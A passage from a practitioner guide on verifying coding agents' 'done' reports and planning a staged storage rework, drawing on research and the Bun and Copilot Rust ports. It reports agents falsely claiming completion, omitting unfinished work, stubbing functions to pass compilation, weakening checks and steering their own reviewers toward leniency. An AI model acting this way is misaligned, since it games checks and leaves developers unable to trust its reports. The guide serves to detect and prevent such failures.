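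Instructions are the easiest of these causes to test. A developer can run the same request in new conversations with and without the line about small changes, ideally several times each, and compare the results. If the agent patches the code either way, the line probably wasn't the main reason.

### Attempted remedies as tests

If training causes false reports, changing the training should reduce them. OpenAI has tried this in several ways, and the results offer some evidence about the cause.

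One remedy was to reward models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. GPT-5 did better than o3 on the missing images, as the argument about graders predicts. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in nearly all of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, so the reward seems to have made reporting more honest in situations like the training exercises but not in general.

This comparison has no control group. Nobody outside OpenAI can test a version of GPT-5.6 without the honesty training, and such a model might have done even worse.

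For GPT-5, OpenAI also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model's release, objects that if training penalises obvious flattery but still rewards pleasing the user, the model may learn to flatter in ways that are harder to notice. Similarly, a grader that penalises the false claim "I read all 221 files" but overlooks a failure to mention unread files could teach the agent to omit the gap instead of lying about it. GPT-5.6-terra and Grok-4.6 did omit gaps more often than they made false claims, but the benchmark can't show whether training caused this.

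*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes OpenAI's most direct attempt to get models to admit where their work falls short. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses how well the answer followed them and notes anything that was unclear. Another model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. One of the 12 evaluations set an impossible task, to write a script that takes essentially no time to run.

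The confession's score depends only on its honesty and is separate from the main answer's score. OpenAI says in Briefly's *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat* that a model's honest admission of cheating "increases its reward rather than decreasing it". In the example with made-up numbers, the agent lost 0.4 points by admitting that six files were missing. With a separately scored confession, it could keep whatever its report had earned and gain more by telling the truth afterwards.

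Confessions could also help to separate motive from ability. Suppose an agent reports that all forty callers in the storage job have moved, but lists in its confession the six that haven't. The agent had the information to report accurately, and the fault lies in what it had learned to put in a report. If it also claims all forty in its confession, it may have lost track of the files or learned that the confession's grader won't notice.

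That last possibility is the weak point of the method, because the confession must also be graded. Checking whether a confession is complete requires identifying what the agent left undone, which for a long coding job means comparing the request with the whole transcript. A scoring model given only the request, the final report and the confession would have no information about the six files.

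## Checking whether the work is finished

A developer has the request, the code and the transcript, so they can check more than a scoring model can when it reads only the agent's report and confession. The easiest check is to ask the agent directly, but this reveals only what the agent will admit. The developer can also test the code or compare each claim in the report with the transcript.

### Asking the agent

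In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that agents usually admitted a gap at once when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions. More open questions also worked. He once had agents build a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, and their first version gave away one of the intermediate answers in the question. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

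Asking the model early about problems in its work can save time. Greenblatt had a model merge several approaches to a task, and its summary didn't make clear that one of them was blatantly cheating. The model said so as soon as he asked, but he had already wasted time having it merge and tune the approaches.

He gives no counts. An admission is a useful lead, but "yes, everything is complete" is only another work report.

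The wording of the question also matters. "That's all forty moved over, right?" encourages the agent to say yes, and "What did you miss?" implies that something is missing. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes took even "please look for issues in X" as a hint that there was one. Once, an agent kept asking him where the issue was when there wasn't one, though he admits that his messages were confusing.

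Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how a prompt can lead a model to report faults in correct code. They showed five models correct and faulty solutions to short programming tasks and asked whether each solution met the requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 35.9% of the correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no. This rose to 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 87.9% when it also had to fix any code it rejected. The effect varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only from 58.5% with the simplest prompt to 62.3% with the longest.

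These models are old, and they couldn't run the code. But nearly half of the mistaken rejections claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could test, so it seems sensible to ask for evidence. A neutral question should also make it easy to answer that nothing is missing:

> For each thing I asked for, tell me whether it is finished, partly finished or not started, and point to the file or command output that shows this. If everything is finished, say so.

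In the storage job, the developer could ask the agent to list the forty callers and the state of each. Listing them one by one makes the agent less likely to overlook the last six, and the developer can check any line.

### Exit checklists

Greenblatt tried to make his unattended agents check their own work before stopping. Written instructions to be thorough helped little because the agents often ignored them. A checklist that included reviewing whether they had followed the instructions helped somewhat. Also requiring a subagent to review the work helped more.

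The agents didn't follow the checklist properly without a stop hook, a script that the harness runs whenever an agent tries to finish. The hook made them promise that they had finished, but the promise was sometimes false.

The agents also took shortcuts. They would fix some of the problems from an early step and then rush through the remaining steps, or document a problem instead of fixing it. Greenblatt had to make them restart the list after each round of fixes.

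With Opus 4.6, he thought a very thorough checklist did more harm than good, because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. But without one, it often skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter checklist and a review by another AI, often followed by a new worker with a fresh context. This mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated.

A hook can also test the code instead of waiting for a promise. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, describes hooks that run a script and keep the agent working until the script passes. In the storage job, the script could search the project for calls to the old storage functions and fail if it found any. The search would find the six export files even if the agent printed a false promise.

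Even this hook isn't a guarantee, because Claude Code overrides it after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row. An agent might also weaken the check instead of fixing the code, so Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests a second hook that stops the agent from editing test files while it fixes a bug.

### Agreeing on what "done" means

A script or a reviewer needs a definition of "done". The Anthropic engineer who built a system for long coding runs had the agents write one before they wrote any code, in what the engineer called a sprint contract. A sprint was a stage of work on one feature, and each went roughly like this:

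1. The coding agent proposed what it would build and how to verify that it worked.
2. An evaluator agent checked that this was the right thing to build.
3. The two revised the proposal until they agreed.
4. The coding agent built the feature, and the evaluator tested it against the contract.

The contracts were detailed. In a project to build a tool for making video games, the third sprint's contract had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. According to the engineer, the evaluator's findings were specific enough for the coding agent to act on without investigating further.

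The engineer didn't test the contracts separately from the rest of the system, so it isn't clear how much they contributed. Two models can also agree on the wrong criteria. In the storage job, both might overlook the accountants' export, so the developer should at least read the list and add what is missing. A useful criterion is one that anyone can check, such as "An order saved today appears in tonight's export", unlike "The storage layer is robust", which the agent can say about any design.

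### Tests, diffs and running the program

Mechanical checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Anthropic recommends asking for the command the agent ran and its output, because reading this evidence is quicker than repeating the check. The output has to be complete, since an agent can filter out lines that show a problem.

A passing test is weak evidence if it would also have passed before the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes finding such tests by running the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test for the lost orders would save two orders at the same time. It should fail with the plain files and pass with the database, though it may have to run many times because the old program loses orders only sometimes.

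A failing test doesn't always mean that the work is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, and that these tests can reject other valid solutions. For example, an old test that looks for an order in a particular data file would fail after an agent moved the orders to a database, even if the new code worked correctly.

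The diff shows whether the agent changed more than it should have. FrontierCode checks this automatically, with limits on which files an agent may edit and how many lines it may change. Because the diff leaves out untouched files, the developer also needs to search the whole project for code that should have been removed.

Running the program from end to end can reveal faults in the connections between parts that work separately. In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode. The agent tested the plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program. The startup took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it still hung.

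The Anthropic engineer had a similar experience with a game-making tool that a single agent had built. The tool looked about right, but when the engineer tried to play a game, the characters appeared and didn't respond to the controls. For the storage job, the equivalent check is to save an order, run the nightly export and look for the order in it.

### Passing tests and mergeable work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human code review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

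Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

That study was small, and its reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

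After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were rejected for style, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on their ability. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark for this question, FrontierCode, in June 2026. Open-source maintainers wrote standards for 150 tasks, and a change scores zero if it fails any requirement they consider essential for merging. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores are already dated, because Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

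One FrontierCode task resembles a smaller version of the storage job. The agent had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, so testing the program's behaviour would not have revealed the problem. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new destination.

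### Separate evaluators

Someone has to read the code to find problems like that, and a second agent can do some of the reading. A separate evaluator should also be less prone to self-attribution bias.

Besides the planning and coding agents, the Anthropic engineer's system had an evaluator that tested the running program through a web browser and graded it. A sprint failed if the grade on any criterion was too low.

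Building the game-making tool with three agents cost over 20 times as much as building it with one. The three agents built a much more ambitious program, in which the engineer could actually play a game, so not all of the extra cost went on checking. The comparison is also based on only one run of each setup.

At first, the evaluator found real problems, explained them away as unimportant, and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements to disagree with, and revised its instructions to correct them. This took several rounds, and even then the evaluator missed bugs in less accessible parts of the program.

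When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model could do reliably by itself, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't record any sound.

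Having a second model read the code once takes less compute. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. The reviewer, which couldn't run any code, saw the problem and the first model's solution, then submitted either the same solution or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
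|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review helped when the writer was GPT-5.5, whose solutions left more to fix. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the stronger writer, it broke many more solutions than it fixed. Review also raised the cost per problem to about 1.6 to 2.3 times that of the writer alone. The problems were short and self-contained, but the damage suggests that a reviewer should report faults with evidence rather than replace the code.

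A finding still needs evidence when many reviewers agree on it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some had been told to argue against the finding. One practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### What the reviewer should see first

A reviewer that starts with the worker's account may repeat it. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more. When the worker launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that made the review less critical.

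Greenblatt got better results by telling reviewers not to trust existing descriptions of the work and by naming the kind of cheating to look for. It is therefore safer for the developer to write the reviewer's instructions, and to have the reviewer examine the code, run the checks and record its findings before it sees the work report. The reviewer can then list where the report differs from its findings. No published study seems to have tested this order, but it follows from Greenblatt's experience and from Advani's finding that models tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success.

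The reviewer still needs to know what the developer asked for. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and wrote a conversation for each design in which a developer and an agent had agreed on the details. In one, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design gave them five minutes. A reviewer who sees only the design can't tell that this is wrong.

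Every reviewer started in a new session. A reviewer given the conversation along with the design found 94.8% of the places where the design had left out an agreed decision, compared with 62.4% for the same model given only the design. The conversation made almost no difference for defects visible in the design itself (87.5% with it and 88.4% without).

The reviewers examined designs, not finished code, and models both planted the defects and judged whether the reviewers had found them. The conversations also contained agreements about a design, not an agent's praise for its own work. A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the request and the agreed criteria, but withhold the worker's account of how well it met them.

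A more elaborate review isn't necessarily better. Farrag also tested a five-stage review by several agents, which found 44.9% of the planted defects in about nine minutes. One reviewer working from the same document found 50.4% in under two minutes. *Cross-Context Review* puts a single review at about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for the session that produced the work.

Reviewers also report problems that aren't there. Anthropic warns that a reviewer looking for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needless code. It recommends limiting the review to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found, in a benchmark of multi-round code review, that models sometimes relied on old comments or outdated code and reported a defect again after the developer had fixed it.

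### Checking claims against the transcript

Most reviewers judge the code, but a developer who plans to rely on the agent's work report needs to know whether the report is true. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check this. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the transcript up to that point. For each claim, it gives a verdict, the evidence and its reasons. Its instructions cover the four kinds of false claim the researchers had found in earlier cases.

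The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both with macro-F1, which combines missed claims and false alarms into one figure and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline scored 80.42%.

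FaithDetector would catch about 87 out of 100 unfaithful claims and raise about nine false alarms, while the baseline would catch about 60 and raise about 16. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this discrepancy, which the baseline missed.

The score may be somewhat too high, because the same team built the detector and labelled the claims, so the detector and the labels could share mistakes. The method also needs a full transcript, and it checks only the claims in a report, so the developer still has to compare the report with the request to catch omissions.

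### Checking one "done" report

A developer can apply the same method by hand to a short report. Suppose the agent's report on the storage job had one more sentence and read: "Done. The whole application now uses the new database layer, and all tests pass. Two clerks can now save at the same moment without losing an order."

| Claim | Check | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The whole application now uses the new database layer" | Search every source file for calls to the old storage functions | Six export files still call them | False |
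| "All tests pass" | Find the last test run in the transcript, confirm that it came after the last edit, and run the tests again | They pass, but none covers the export | True |
| "Two clerks can now save at the same moment without losing an order" | Look in the transcript for a test of this; if there is none, write one and run it on the old and new code | The agent never tested it; the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | Unsupported when the agent wrote it, but true |
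| "Done" | Save an order, run the nightly export and look for the order | The order is missing | False |

The first check is a single search, and it is enough to show that the claim is false.

The second claim is true but could easily mislead, because a developer who checked only the tests would have accepted the work. The third takes the most effort to check, since somebody has to write a test, but it concerns the fault that prompted the job.

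The last check would have exposed the problem even if the developer had never heard of the six files. It requires only knowing that the accountants use the export. Yang and colleagues recommend that a corrected report keep the claims that hold up and state what remains to be done. Here, it might read:

> Thirty-four of the forty callers now use the database. The other six, which produce the nightly export, still read the old data files, so the export will miss new orders until I switch them to the database. All existing tests pass, but none covers the export. A new test confirms that two clerks can save at the same moment without losing an order.

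## Planning and supervising a large rework

Searches and tests can show that six callers were never moved, but not whether the shop needed a database. The developer has to decide that before the agent edits anything, then plan the work so that a gap like the missing export shows up early.

### Getting a fair assessment

By the time the developer in the storage session insisted on the redesign, the conversation already contained the agent's praise for the old design and its argument for a lock. Asking again there would probably get more of the same. It is better to open two new conversations, and ask for the best case for replacing the design in one and for keeping it in the other. Neither prompt should mention who wrote the code or which answer the developer hopes for. The prompt for replacement might read:

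> Make the strongest honest case for replacing this project's file storage with a database. Support each point with a file and line number, a command and its output, or a test I can run. List separately anything that depends on the shop's plans.

A model that has to argue for one side will nearly always find something to say, so the developer should compare the evidence, not how well each side is argued. Evidence for replacing the files could include a test in which an order is lost, the list of forty callers, and recent changes that had to touch several of those callers at once. Evidence for keeping the files could include a lock that makes the same test pass and the fact that no test covers the export.

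A model's unsupported verdict is unreliable even on simpler questions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether an implementation was correct, and they were right 53% of the time. Unsupported verdicts on whether a design is adequate are unlikely to be better, because that question is vaguer. No published study seems to have tested the two-conversation method.

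Both cases will probably include a time estimate. Agents often quote the time a person would need, so the developer should disregard "three weeks" and ask for counts of the files to change, the missing tests, and the decisions that only a person can make. A small trial is better still. Claude converted three of Bun's source files to Rust before Sumner let it convert all 1,448.

Sumner also compared several ways to deal with Bun's long run of crashes and memory leaks. The team could have kept fixing them one by one, or enforced a strict style guide through code review, which was the original plan. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes automatically, but porting Bun by hand would have meant a year without new features, and that was out of the question. Sumner decided to spend a week testing whether a new model could do the port, and didn't expect it to work.

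For the shop, a lock might stop the lost orders, but a plan to open five branches next year would still favour the database.

### Fixing the target before the first edit

The agents that Thillen and colleagues tested did far better when given a detailed description of the refactoring, and some improved when they proposed a plan before implementing it. A developer can combine the two by asking the agent for a few designs, choosing and correcting one, and giving it back as the specification.

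*Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, summarises a study of 3,553 coding-agent sessions. Requirements that arrived after coding had started led to about twice as much deleted code as other edits did. Warning the agent that a change was coming made no measurable difference. The final programs passed about as many tests either way, so the harm was mostly extra time and tokens. The only warning tested was one sentence long, so the study doesn't show how much work a written specification would save.

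A page is enough for the storage job. It should name the functions of the new storage module, describe the database tables, list what is out of scope, and state what happens when two clerks change the same order.

The project's standing instructions may need changing too. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026), whose text is also AI-written, describes a test of Claude Code with an out-of-date CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code pointed out that the file was out of date in 79 of 80 runs, yet mostly followed it. Adding one instruction about which source takes precedence raised the share of runs that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. If the shop's CLAUDE.md still says that orders live in plain files, an agent might notice the conflict and write to the files anyway.

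Prohibitions may work better than advice in such instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", while the rules that hurt were positive directives. But random rules raised scores as much as expert-written ones, by 13.8 percentage points on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, so the content of a rule may matter less than developers assume. In a rework, developers who write such a prohibition also have to specify which code is unrelated.

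### Listing the behaviour to keep

An inventory lists what the program does now and must still do after the rework. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes moving a blogging program called DasBlog to a newer web framework, a job that began in 2017. Existing settings, themes, news feeds, web addresses and passwords had to keep working. A description of the new framework would not have included these requirements.

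Each item needs a test, and someone should read what the test compares. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm* that a test file without assertions runs the code but doesn't verify what it does. An agent could add many such files and truthfully report that all tests pass.

The inventory should also cover small conditions in the code, because agents can overlook them when checking a rewrite. *Agent Refactor Reporting* (assay, 2026) studied this after a false completion report on Oakridge, assay's own production program. According to the report, everything underneath one application now used a new version of an internal interface, but a later change had to remove old-version code that the migration had left behind.

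The team then gave agents finished refactors of real Oakridge code, each with the log of the session in which it was supposedly written and signed off. They had removed one check (a condition the program should test) from the code. A hidden test failed until the agent put the check back.

| Refactor that the agents verified | Models | Sessions in which an agent restored the check |
|---|---|---|
| Code moved to new modules, with old and new side by side in the log | 3 | 36 of 36 |
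| 693-line rewrite | 3 | 2 of 17 |
| 2,782-line rewrite | 12 | 8 of 74 |
| Rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 2 | 11 of 11 |

Agents seem to find a missing check easily when they can match old code with new code piece by piece. They did about as badly on the 693-line rewrite as on one four times as long, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. In 23 of the 74 sessions on the longer rewrite, the missing check was part of a new fix rather than the old behaviour, and no agent restored it. Comparing old and new code presumably wouldn't have helped in those sessions.

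This is a small study of a single codebase. The refactors differed in several ways besides whether each old check had a visible counterpart, and different sets of models worked on them. The team acknowledges that its sessions don't isolate the effect of a visible counterpart. In a further test on a real Oakridge change, agents restored the check in 0 of 11 sessions, but limits on which files they could edit made a correct repair impossible. The agents still gave ten verdicts of "complete", when they could have reported the gap. The experiments also didn't answer the team's original question, which was whether agents trust their own earlier "done" more than a teammate's.

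Even so, the results suggest a simple precaution, which is to keep a table that lists each old condition beside its place in the new code. Suppose each of the shop's six export files leaves out cancelled orders. The agent could easily drop that condition when replacing all six with one database query, and an empty cell in the table would show that it was missing.

### Working in stages

Uncaught mistakes make later work worse. Gupta tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% when the requests came in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and if those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Once somebody had checked the agents' code, it was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

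When Gupta told agents "that's wrong" after a failed request and allowed one round of repairs, completion rose from 51% to 59%. A developer can usually give more useful feedback than that, such as the output of a failing test.

Each stage of a rework should therefore end in a program that runs, because otherwise there is little to check. The agent also shouldn't choose the check. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system in which the agent calls one general verification tool, and the software selects the checks based on the project's contents.

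The last stage has to remove the old code. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents can pass a migration's tests by copying the original implementation. Its benchmark of 20 whole-repository migrations therefore first audits whether the migration happened, and then tests the program's behaviour. In the storage job, a module called "database" could contain a renamed copy of the old file functions. A search for the old names would find nothing, but moving the old data folder away and saving an order would reveal the copy, because the order would appear in a new file.

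### When to stop

Agents may keep editing for as long as a developer keeps asking, even after saying that the code needs no more work. The developer should choose a stopping rule before the work starts and apply it to the diff, regardless of whether the agent says it is finished. One workable rule is to end the job when every item in the inventory passes its check and the old code is gone. Any later edit then needs a failing test or an unmet requirement to justify it.

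A rule for when to abandon the redesign also helps. If the trial on three callers breaks the program repeatedly or takes far longer than expected, the developer should reconsider the redesign before work starts on the other thirty-seven.

Asking an agent at the end to "remove anything unnecessary" is an unreliable way to clean up. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, agents that audited their own diffs found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they flagged was needed. Automatic pruning based on the available tests caught 67%, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task. It is safer to have the agent list candidates for removal and let the developer choose.

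### How Sumner ported Bun

Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating Bun's old language, Zig, into Rust. A second document recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner also read over them.

The three-file trial and the full conversion came next. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others with fresh contexts looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching their output and changing the instructions when something went wrong.

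Within two minutes of starting, agents in the same working folder were disrupting each other's work by running commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands. Later, Sumner asked the agents to get all the program's packages to compile. Some replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that compile but don't do the job. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

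The stubs are an example of an agent satisfying the wording of an instruction without doing the work. "Make it compile" was a poor definition of done, and the tests were a better one. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

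The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the code worked for the developers but failed for users.

Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had written 64 where the old code had 2,048 and left a comment saying the number was a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The test suite had missed the problem, but searching the code for "stand-in" would have found it.

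Sumner puts the cost of the port at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) examined Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it, so the port seems to be in wide use.

### How GitHub moved its Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agent. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

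Sumner had replaced everything at once, because an incremental rewrite adds temporary code that "you hope gets deleted eventually". GitHub accepted such temporary code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests and adds that a bridge between the two languages let old and new components run together. The team relied on automated tests and human review and kept adding features throughout.

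GitHub promoted the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this only narrowly true, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. The tokens cost about $120,000, and Toub estimates spending about three weeks of working time on the port.

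GitHub's approach suits the shop better than Sumner's. A developer working alone can't supervise 64 agents, and the clerks need the program every day. Replacing everything at once means a long stretch in which nothing runs, as with Bun, where none of the code worked when the agents finished writing it.

### Why a port is easier than a new architecture

Both teams started with a working program, so they could answer most questions about what the new one should do by checking the old one. Given the same input, the two versions should produce the same output, and a difference usually means a mistake. Engineer's Codex makes the same point but adds that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour.

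The old program cannot serve as a reference for the parts of a new architecture that are supposed to behave differently. The order-tracking program should mostly behave as before, but it must stop losing orders when two clerks save at once, so "same as before" is the wrong test for the fault that prompted the rework. If both clerks edit the same order, the database could keep the later version, reject it or ask the second clerk what to do. The developer must decide which of these is correct before anyone can write a test for it.

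The two ports are also successes that companies selling coding agents chose to publicise. They show that such projects can work with strong tests and close supervision, but not how often similar attempts fail.

### A plan for the storage layer

The plan below starts from the original program, in which all forty callers still use the plain files. The developer starts a new conversation for each stage and supplies the target design and the inventory as files, so that compaction can't lose them.

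| Stage | Instruction to the agent | Check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | "List every file that reads or writes orders, and every condition it applies to them. Write tests for what the program does now, including the nightly export, and one for two clerks saving at once. Do not change the program." | A separate search finds the same forty files. The test for two clerks fails, and the others pass. |
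| 2. Lock | "Put a lock around the save function. Change nothing else." | The test for two clerks passes many times in a row. The diff contains only the lock. |
| 3. Trial | "Create the storage module in the target design, but keep using the plain files. Move three callers to it, including one export file." | All tests pass. The developer reads the whole diff and notes how long the work took. |
| 4. Other callers | "Move the remaining thirty-seven callers the same way. For each condition in the inventory, give its place in the new code." | No file outside the module touches the data files. Every condition has a place. The export of a copy of yesterday's data hasn't changed. |
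| 5. Database | "Write a database version of the module with the same functions, and a script that copies the orders into it. Do not switch the live program over." | On a copy of the live data, both versions give the same orders and the same export. The database version passes the test for two clerks without the lock. |
| 6. Switch | "Write the commands to back up the files, copy the orders and switch to the database. I will run them after closing time." | A test order from each clerk's computer appears in an export before the shop opens. |
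| 7. Removal | "Delete the file storage code, the lock and the copying script. Update CLAUDE.md." | With the old data folder moved away, the program runs, all tests pass and no new data files appear. |

The search in stage 1 should cover the name of the data folder as well as the storage functions, because a file might open the data directly.

Moving the callers before adding the database makes an incomplete stage 4 much less dangerous. If the agent again stops after thirty-four files and reports that it has finished, the other six still read the same data as those thirty-four. The accountants get their export, and the developer can find the remaining files with a search. Stage 5 then changes what happens inside one module, so the forty callers don't have to change again.

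If the shop's expansion falls through, the developer can stop after any of the first five stages. Stage 6 is harder to reverse, because the old files go out of date as soon as a clerk saves an order to the database. After that, going back means copying the new orders into the files.

If a check fails, the developer gives the agent the command and its output, and the next stage waits. After stage 7, a reviewer in a fresh context receives the target design, the inventory and this instruction:

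> Report only gaps that break a listed behaviour or a stated requirement, and give a command that demonstrates each one. If there are none, say so. Do not change any code.

The developer has the agent fix the gaps that those commands confirm, reruns the checks from stage 7 and closes the job. If the reviewer also suggests clearer function names, the developer can leave those changes for later.
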